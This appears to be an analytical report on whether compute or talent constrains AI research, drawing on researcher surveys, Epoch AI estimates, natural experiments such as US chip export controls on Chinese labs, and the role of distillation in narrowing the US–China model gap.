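*The Main Resource is the Human* (April 2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reported that compute was not the main constraint on the AI researchers CSET had surveyed. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) gives more detail on the survey. In 2022 it received 533 full or partial responses from a list of about 31,000 researchers in the United States, so the people who answered may not be typical.

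Ninety percent of respondents rated specialized knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to the success of their most significant recent project, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute. These ratings don't show which was scarcer. Respondents also said what they would spend money on first if a project's budget doubled, which is better evidence of scarcity. About half would hire people, and only about a fifth would buy compute.

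The survey suggests that a lack of compute changed projects more often than it stopped them. Over the previous two years, 76% of respondents had at least sometimes revised a project because of it, but 43% had never rejected one for that reason. The heaviest users of compute, whose work most resembles that of a leading AI lab, were the most worried about getting enough in future. CSET concluded that restricting access to compute would slow some kinds of AI research much more than others.

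OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months after the survey, and the field has changed a lot since. At the conferences Hao and colleagues studied, foundation-model papers grew from 2% of accepted papers in 2022 to 35% in 2024. In Chen's data, the median computing speed of the hardware reported in papers rose about 14-fold between 2020 and 2025. Allen and Taufer (2026) write in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* that industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024 and that Epoch AI identified none from academia.

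In 2022, academic and industry researchers reported using similar numbers of GPU-hours. An April 2024 survey in *$100K or 100 Days* (2024) found that a typical academic could use four GPUs for days at a time. One respondent sometimes waited two or three days for GPUs. Most respondents said they would run more expensive experiments if they had the hardware.

The US government has begun lending researchers compute through a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). CSET's *The NAIRR Pilot* puts the initial capacity at about 5,000 H100 equivalents, most of it not available all year. That is about a twentieth of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2023. About 900 research teams and educators used the program in its first two and a half years. The newer surveys show how little compute academics have, but they don't include CSET's comparison of compute with talent,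 so we can't tell from them whether researchers would now put chips ahead of talent.

### Discoveries at the richest companies

In April 2026, Epoch AI argued that many of the most notable innovations have come from the organizations with the most compute. Its examples were scaling laws, reasoning models and modern language models based on the Transformer, all developed at Google or OpenAI.

Compute probably mattered to different degrees in the three cases. The Transformer needed only one eight-chip machine, and OpenAI's early scaling laws came largely from small models, although the team needed many of them. Of the three discoveries, reasoning models most likely took a lot of compute, because they rely on reinforcement learning, where small tests are least reliable.

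Copying a result has sometimes taken less compute than producing it first. After OpenAI announced o1, the first reasoning model, several labs followed with their own within months, some using several times less training compute. Epoch AI cites a similar case in biology. Within seven months of the release of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, a small academic team came fairly close to its performance. The team used about half as much training compute and knew only the outline of the model's design. These cases suggest that compute helps a lab more in making a discovery first than in copying one, but they provide no evidence about discoveries that nobody made.

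Three famous examples are also a poor sample. Google and OpenAI employed many of the field's best researchers and had access to a lot of chips. A list that included rotary position embedding, Muon and DeepSeek's attention method would look less one-sided. A fair count would start with a list of important methods chosen without regard to where they came from, then compare each organization's share of the list with its compute and number of researchers at the time.

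Meta is the strongest case of a company whose research results did not match its supply of chips. *Estimates of GPU or equivalent resources of large AI players*, a tally posted on LessWrong, uses an estimate that Meta received about 150,000 H100 chips in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of that year. OpenAI nevertheless introduced reasoning models in 2024. However, Meta's researchers had only some of the company's chips, because it also needed chips for its other AI applications.

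Meta's record also depends on what is counted. Researchers used its Llama models more than any others in the papers Hao and colleagues studied, and the company ranked fourth by number of papers, ahead of Stanford. It also developed multi-token prediction, which DeepSeek then adopted. But it reportedly discussed abandoning Llama 4 Behemoth, an unreleased open model, in favor of a closed one, and it hired heavily for its new Superintelligence Labs. Meta already has a great many chips, so its heavy spending on researchers probably means it thinks it is short of people rather than chips.

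Epoch AI thinks that xAI, now SpaceXAI, probably got less out of the compute it used to train Grok 3 and Grok 4 than it would have with other labs' methods. One possible reason is that the company scaled up its final training runs faster than it improved its methods. Outsiders don't know how it divided its compute, so they can't tell whether it ran too few experiments, chose them badly or had too little time, having been founded only in 2023.

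Anthropic did well with less compute than OpenAI. Jared Kaplan and other researchers behind OpenAI's scaling laws helped found the company in 2021, and at first it had far fewer chips than OpenAI. Epoch AI has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement. By 2025 it was a serious rival to OpenAI in coding, although it spent only about half as much on R&D compute that year. Anthropic is therefore a good example of what a strong team can do, but not of a compute-poor lab. Its founders had also learned much of what they knew at OpenAI, which had more compute. The size of the gap in Anthropic's first years is uncertain because Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, has not published a record of its capacity.

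The leading companies may be too similar in compute for a comparison to settle much. The table applies the exponent of 0.43 derived from *Takeoff Forecast* to Epoch AI's compute estimates for the end of 2025, on the assumption that every company devotes the same share of its compute to experiments.

| Company | H100 equivalents, December 2025 | 90% interval | Expected slowdown relative to OpenAI |
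|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | None |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 1.04 times |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 1.2 times |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 1.3 times |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 1.6 times |

Even the largest expected difference, a factor of 1.6, is small compared with the roughly sixfold advantage of top researchers over median ones in the *Takeoff Forecast* poll. Better staff or management could easily hide the effect of compute among these five companies. Their results therefore do not show what happens to a lab with a tenth or a hundredth of the compute.

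### Success also brings compute

OpenAI acquired most of its 2025 compute after ChatGPT had made it famous, so those chips were partly a result of its earlier research. A fairer comparison uses the compute a lab had before a discovery, which rules out comparing OpenAI's 2025 compute with its invention of reasoning models in 2024. On that basis, Meta's purchases in 2023 weaken the link between chips and results.

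Chips can also move to companies that can make better use of them. SpaceX now rents some of its capacity to other firms, including Anthropic and Google, presumably because it expects to earn more that way than by using the chips for its own models. If labs with successful research can outbid others for chips, compute will correlate with good results even where the compute did not cause the results.

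Researchers also move between labs. Epoch AI puts the pay of a junior research scientist at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Good researchers may also move to run larger experiments, although most academics in CSET's survey did not name compute as a major reason they might leave for industry. A comparison that ignores talent will therefore attribute to chips some of the output that comes from having better researchers. But if years of access to chips make people better at research, as Liang Wenfeng believes, adjusting for talent removes part of compute's real effect. Yue's comparison has this problem, because what researchers learn at the company also improves their university papers.

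Studies of publications also miss whatever leading companies discover and keep secret, and those companies run the experiments that use the most compute. In Hao's data, Google, Microsoft, Tsinghua University, Meta and Stanford published the most foundation-model papers. OpenAI is not in the top five, so a ranking by papers would put it behind Meta, although it developed two of Epoch AI's three examples.

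### Toward a fair test

Giving out compute at random would be the best way to separate its effect from the effects of talent and money. Boudou and McKeon (2024), in *Innovation Under Resource Constraints*, found something close to this in XSEDE, a US government program that gave scientists time on supercomputers. A committee judged how much time each project needed without knowing how much was available. Staff then used a formula to cut the amounts to fit the supply. How much a project lost depended largely on how busy the machines were that quarter, which was unrelated to the project's quality.

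Boudou and McKeon followed 711 projects that began receiving time between 2015 and 2022. They adjusted for the committee's recommendation, the field, the year and the share of funding from the National Science Foundation, which the formula took into account. Projects that received 10 percentage points more of the recommended time produced about 15% more papers. An increase from 59% to 100% of the recommended time corresponded to about 60% more papers. Output therefore rose roughly in proportion to compute, a far stronger effect than an exponent of 0.20 or 0.43 implies.

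The extra papers did not receive significantly more citations on average, but they covered newer and less popular topics, as expected if compute mainly lets researchers try more things. However, Boudou and McKeon counted only papers that scientists had linked to the program, so a scientist who received less computing time and wrote other papers without it would look less productive than they were. The projects also came from all the sciences, most often materials research, and a large physics simulation may be harder to shrink than a test of a language model.

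*Computers and Science* (2026) provides causal evidence from an earlier period, when 184 American universities got their first computers. Because the universities installed them at different times, the researchers could compare fields that relied heavily on calculation with fields that did not. Within a decade, the calculation-heavy fields gained in output and citations per paper. However, these universities were getting their first computer, which is a different change from expanding from a thousand GPUs to ten thousand.

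In 2013, New Zealand's Health Research Council began awarding grants by lottery, choosing at random among applicants whose proposals had passed an initial review. *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity* compared winners and losers among 88 researchers over an average of 3.8 years. But that lottery was for health research money, and no one appears to have run a similar one for AI compute.

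The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) could run a lottery for compute whenever it has more good applicants than chips. It would have to give some teams several times as much compute as others and follow them all for years, including those that published nothing. Independent researchers could then measure the compute-equivalent gain of each team's methods on larger models, a better measure of progress than citations. To find out whether a shortage hurts more by preventing experiments or by making final training runs smaller, the program could let some winners use the extra compute only for small tests and others only for one large run.

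Even that would mostly cover university groups, where ten times the usual allotment is only about 40 GPUs. A leading company could get closer to the answer by randomly assigning some teams shorter queues for chips and counting how many of their ideas end up in its next model. If any lab has tried this, it has not published the result.

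## What changes in chip access have done to the pace of Chinese labs

Since 2022, the US government has repeatedly changed how many AI chips Chinese labs can get, for reasons that had little to do with the quality of any one lab's research. This makes the export controls a rough natural experiment. If fewer chips mean slower research, Chinese labs should have lost ground after each restriction and regained some after each relaxation.

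The experiment is imperfect. The controls cover every Chinese lab at once, so there is no similar, unaffected group for comparison. Labs expected some of the rules and bought chips early. Outsiders don't know how much compute each lab had before and after a change. Epoch AI's record of the gap between Chinese and American models starts in 2023, after the first rule, so it offers no baseline.

### Changes in access since 2022

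- October 2022: The US restricts sales of Nvidia's A100 and H100 to China. Nvidia then offers Chinese customers the H800, which RAND says matches the H100's performance.
- October 2023: A second rule bans the H800. It also requires a license to sell advanced chips anywhere in the world to companies with headquarters in China, according to *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*. Nvidia can still sell the H20, with less than a sixth of the H100's computing performance.
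- April 2025: The US requires a license for the H20, which halts sales. In July it tells Nvidia that it will grant licenses.
- January 2026: The US begins to review license applications for chips up to about the level of the H200.
- May 31, 2026: Officials confirm that the 2023 license requirement still covers Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, as *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau* (2026) explains.
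- November 19, 2026: The US requires licenses for chips in overseas data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

The first rule did little to reduce the speed of the chips Chinese labs could buy. According to RAND, officials recognized the H800 problem within a month but took a year to fix it. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s. Any effect on research should therefore appear mainly after October 2023, and perhaps well after, since labs kept the chips they already had. The 2026 decisions let Chinese labs buy more chips in China but leave fewer for them to rent abroad.

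### How far behind the Chinese models are

Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, according to Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into a single number. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), uses its own tests, some of them private. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones on 70 narrow tests of cyber skills, as Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465*. Two news reports give the gap between the US and China as a percentage: *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), which cites Bloomberg Intelligence, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily.

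| Source | Comparison | Period | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and US models | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models | Since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 and US models | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| UK AISI, in Clark | Open-weight and closed models, cyber skills | 2026 | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025 |
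| Bloomberg Intelligence | Chinese and US models | June 2026 | 6%, down from an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year |
| China Daily | Chinese and US models | October 2026 | About 3% |

The lag has not grown since the controls began, and in 2026 it seems to have shrunk. Comparisons of open and closed models are relevant because most of the strongest open models are Chinese. The percentages are harder to interpret because, on a test where every model scores above 90%, a large difference in ability may produce a gap of only 3 points.

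How far DeepSeek's V4 appears to trail the best American models depends heavily on the choice of tests. It was about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report and eight months behind on CAISI's. V4 scored 74% on a test of scientific reasoning, close to the 79% of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but 44% on a private test of translating programs between programming languages, where GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

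A lag in months also depends on how the analyst handles the gaps between releases. Labs release models every few weeks or months, and two models seldom have exactly the same score, as scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* In AISI's cyber tests, V4 fell between GPT-5, from August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5, from November. V4 came out in April 2026, so its lag is about eight months counted from GPT-5 or five from Claude Opus 4.5. scaling01 prefers to fit smooth lines through both countries' models and compare the lines.

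The results for Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on July 16, 2026, are even more uneven. It beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a ranking of front-end coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, the British and American institutes published a *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In 41 tasks based on real flaws in a browser engine, K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, the most severe outcome, while the best American models did so in about 20.

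The time between releases is an even rougher measure of pace, because each company decides which models get a new version number, partly for commercial reasons. DeepSeek took about sixteen months to go from V3 to V4, but Epoch AI's data include five other DeepSeek models or updates in between. OpenAI released GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 within about four months.

Epoch AI's estimates of training compute tell more about where the shortage shows.

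| Model | Released | Training operations | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 139.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 33 × 10²⁴ | 141.6 |
| Qwen3-235B (July version) | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 145.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 66 × 10²⁴ | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 145.1 |

The Chinese models in the table gained about 6 points in 2025 while their training compute hardly changed. Most of the gain must have come from better methods and data, whether the labs developed these themselves or took them from others. Pre-training DeepSeek's V4 took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, three times as many as V3, assuming six operations per parameter per token. But training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold per year, or about 8.5-fold over the sixteen months between V3 and V4.

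The chip shortage shows most clearly in the size of final training runs, while methods kept improving. This is some evidence against the claim that a shortage harms labs mainly by limiting their experiments. The evidence would be stronger if outsiders could tell how many of the improvements came from the labs themselves.

### Moonshot's expected delay

Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all access to overseas computing, according to people familiar with its plans cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This is the most specific forecast of what a further cut would do. On a six-month schedule, K4 would follow K3 in January 2027. With the delay, it would arrive around the middle of that year, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Moonshot reportedly turns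 to Google and Meta models for distillation*.

Unnamed people made this forecast about a complete cutoff, which has not happened. Data centers that already supply a lot of compute to Chinese companies have until mid-February 2027, 90 days from November 19, to obtain a license, according to Morrison Foerster. Moonshot is trying to rent more capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers.

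The forecast doesn't show which use of compute would cause the delay. Suppose, for illustration, that Moonshot's six-month cycle consists of four months of experiments and two months of final training. The cycle would double if both took twice as long, if only the final training grew to eight months, or if only the experiments grew to ten.

The details of the US rule suggest a focus on the final training run. The rule applies when a data center, or a group of linked ones, supplies Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or roughly 15,800 units, so the threshold is about 760 H100s.

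A lab could do a lot of research on 760 H100s. They provide about 550,000 GPU-hours a month, enough for some 1,800 trials like Hugging Face's standard one. The published tests behind Moonshot's Kimi Linear design would take five to twelve days. Repeating DeepSeek-V3's final run would take about five months, and K4 will surely need more compute than V3 did. A lab can also spread small trials over several unconnected data centers, which is much harder to do with one large run.

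This reasoning has a gap, because tests close to full scale need big clusters too. If Moonshot can't run those tests, it will either delay K4 or train it with less evidence that its new methods work. The rule also requires licenses for selling advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for some American buyers, so small clusters may also become harder to rent.

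Reports about Moonshot's plans are consistent with a shortage of chips for the final training run. The company rents computing abroad to train its models. In July it was looking for more of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for K4, which would be significantly larger than K3, according to Chen's *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (2026). But a much larger model also requires larger tests, and K3 came out of months of work on architecture and training techniques, according to DIGITIMES's *Kimi K3 surge traces to Moonshot AI's GTC roadmap* (2026).

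Serving users may also contribute. *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers within days of K3's release because it lacked compute. Moonshot gave up revenue rather than move still more chips to serving, perhaps to protect training. That choice will get harder if it loses its overseas chips. Chinese chips could take over some of the serving, since researchers at several labs told Nathan Lambert's group that these chips work well for it.

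Z.ai also missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. The remote-access rule took effect too late in the month to explain much of the delay, although one person told Reuters that the rule could push the release into 2027. The same person partly blamed American companies' improved defenses against distillation. In the meantime, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets it match models three to four times as large.

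The rule may provide a better natural experiment over the next year than the earlier ones, because it affects labs unequally. Moonshot depends heavily on rented chips abroad, while Z.ai has partly switched on a data center that runs on Chinese chips. If Moonshot keeps publishing new methods at its usual rate but releases large models late, that will suggest the shortage mostly affects final runs. A drop in new methods would suggest the opposite.

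### Slower research or better efficiency

Two articles written a week apart in early 2025, just after DeepSeek's low training costs startled investors, set out the main policy arguments. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls may be speeding up Chinese AI, because engineers with plenty of chips feel less pressure to use them well, while Chinese engineers have to find efficient methods. It also argued that once China can make its own advanced chips, it will have both the hardware and the better algorithms.

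RAND replied to this argument on three grounds. American companies also work constantly on efficiency, so Chinese progress on it needs no special explanation. Scarcity may encourage efficient methods, but it also limits the experiments and large runs that labs need to discover and exploit them. And the controls had hardly begun to work, since DeepSeek had bought 10,000 A100 chips before the first rule and trained V3 on chips that rule did not cover.

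RAND added that if scarcity produced better research, startups with little compute would lead the field. That is a fair answer to the claim that scarcity is all a lab needs, but it doesn't rule out the milder claim that scarcity pushes a well-funded lab to be more efficient.

Brookings points out that Chinese companies can buy controlled chips on the black market and use others remotely. This complicates its own argument that scarcity forced them to innovate, because the easier it was to get chips in these ways, the less scarcity there was.

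Later evidence gives the efficiency argument some support. CAISI compared V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model of similar ability and price, and found V4 cheaper on five of seven tests. V4 ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. But these figures measure what users pay, which also depends on each company's profit margin, and they are weak evidence about the pace of research.

Training compute is better evidence. CAISI found V4 about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5 took 66 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly seven times as many as V4's pre-training. RAND says algorithmic progress halves the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months, so a lab that only kept up with the field would have needed about half of GPT-5's compute to match it. DeepSeek seems to have used about a seventh. The true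 gap may be smaller, because Epoch AI calls its GPT-5 figure speculative and the V4 figure leaves out post-training. If the gap is real, DeepSeek could have achieved it by finding ways to make do with fewer chips or by learning from American models.

Some evidence also supports RAND's view. V4 still trailed by eight months on CAISI's tests, its designers kept components they had not fully tested, and Moonshot and Z.ai both expect further restrictions to delay them. But RAND's argument doesn't explain why the lag hasn't grown. The US banned the H800 three years ago, which should be long enough for even slow-acting controls to take effect, unless Chinese labs found other ways to get compute.

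The two articles could both be right, since scarcity could make a lab more efficient and still slow its research overall. Neither article estimates the size of either effect.

### Chips the controls did not stop

Besides DeepSeek's early purchases, China stockpiled high-bandwidth memory. News of a planned US ban came out in July 2024, but the ban didn't take effect until December. RAND thinks Chinese buyers used those months to store enough memory to keep domestic chipmakers going for some time.

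Some labs may be using chips that the rules forbid. Bloomberg obtained documents that appear to show Moonshot agreeing to rent 32 servers with Nvidia's banned B300 chips inside China (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). Moonshot disputes the documents. At the usual eight chips per server, the deal would cover only 256 chips, but nobody outside the trade knows how many such deals exist.

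Renting chips abroad was a simpler way for Chinese labs to get compute until November 2026, and the US is now trying to stop it. BIS (2026) said the new rule is meant to prevent companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Data center operators in Asia have begun looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, according to The Business Times.

Chinese chips have been the weakest substitute. In early 2025 RAND reported that Huawei's 910B was only 1.2 times as fast as its predecessor, while leading companies were tripling performance with each generation. Huawei also got at least hundreds of thousands of the silicon dies for its AI chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, in violation of the controls. Z.ai's data center shows that at least one leading lab now relies on domestic chips for part of its work.

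All of this makes a steady lag hard to interpret. Epoch AI weakly guesses that the overall compute gap between American and Chinese labs has not changed much, and that this is why the capability gap has not either. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, a lab with a constant fraction of its rival's compute ends up a fixed distance behind. One would therefore expect a steady lag if compute mattered a great deal, but also if it mattered very little.

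In April 2026 Epoch AI thought the gap was unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, because of the export controls and because China would find it hard to expand chip production quickly. By summer the gap had narrowed on several measures. Chinese labs may have obtained more compute than outsiders thought, or they may have needed less because they could learn from American models.

### Innovating, replicating and distilling

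Epoch AI describes three ways a compute-poor lab could make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute: inventing better methods, replicating other labs' methods, and training on other labs' models. Each narrows the gap only if it helps compute-poor labs more than compute-rich ones. If both kinds of lab become twice as efficient, the gap is still tenfold.

Epoch AI expects little from the first, because it thinks that labs with more compute are likely to innovate faster.

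A lab that replicates a rival's result doesn't have to search for the method, and it knows from the start that the method can work. But even a lab that understood a new model's methods on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train its own version, and the rival would keep making progress in the meantime. MiniMax and Z.ai also still spend far more on other R&D compute than on final training runs, so copying has not removed their need for experiments. American labs learn from Chinese labs too, which publish much of what they find. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that well-known American developers now build products on Chinese open models.

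Distillation is the most lopsided of the three, because the lab with the weaker model has more to gain. It pays only for answers from a model whose research and training the compute-rich lab paid for. Distillation also takes surprisingly little text. Epoch AI estimates that distilling DeepSeek-R1 takes around 4 billion tokens, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on R1's outputs, and the results show both the strengths and the limits of distillation. The table gives the models' scores on AIME and MATH, two sets of competition math problems, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

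| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

On MATH, the 7-billion-parameter model came close to R1, and distillation saved several orders of magnitude of pre-training compute. On GPQA, the same model scored more than 22 points below R1, and the saving was only severalfold. A lab can therefore copy a narrow skill into a small model, but copying broad ability takes a fairly large one.

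Epoch AI relies on two rough comparisons to estimate how much distillation helps broad ability. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training text, though distillation was only one part of its recipe. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the larger models behind them, yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap by several times but doesn't close it. If "several" means three to five, a lab with a tenth of a competitor's compute would perform as if it had between a third and half as much.

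Such a saving would account for most or all of V4's unexplained efficiency, but that doesn't show that DeepSeek got it this way. In early 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. In September it linked more than 23 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot, according to Constantin, and OpenAI said that users connected to Moonshot had tried to extract its models' reasoning. These accusations come from competitors with a commercial interest in stopping the practice, and the number of exchanges doesn't measure how much the resulting models improved.

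Kimi K3 was strong at building web pages but weak at writing exploits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests heavy distillation as a possible explanation, and the uneven results are at least consistent with that. A lab can distill only what appears in a public model's outputs. Public versions of the leading American models have safeguards against helping with cyberattacks, so their outputs contain plenty of good web pages but few working exploits. Moonshot may also have been less interested in exploits.

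Copying can hide slow research for as long as a lab follows others. In an invented example, American labs discover 12 useful methods a year, and a Chinese lab adopts each one six months later, so it always lacks the latest six. It also discovers three methods a year itself, which it publishes and the American labs adopt at once. Now a chip shortage cuts its own discoveries from three a year to one. The lab is still six months behind, and no benchmark shows that its research has slowed by two-thirds. (A severe enough shortage would show, because checking and adopting other labs' methods takes experiments too.)

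The loss would appear if the lab tried to take the lead. Once it caught up, it would have nothing left to copy and would advance only as fast as its own research allowed, at one discovery a year instead of three. It might still lead in a single field, as K3 did in front-end coding, by adding a few of its own ideas to what it learned from others. Epoch AI notes that catching up by copying makes this kind of lead easier to gain.

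Labs that follow the leaders would also slow down if the leaders became harder to copy, which began to happen in 2026. A person familiar with Moonshot said that new safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic had slowed its work, although they did not reduce its supply of chips. If that is right, Moonshot's earlier pace depended partly on American models. Moonshot responded by distilling from Google's and Meta's latest models instead.
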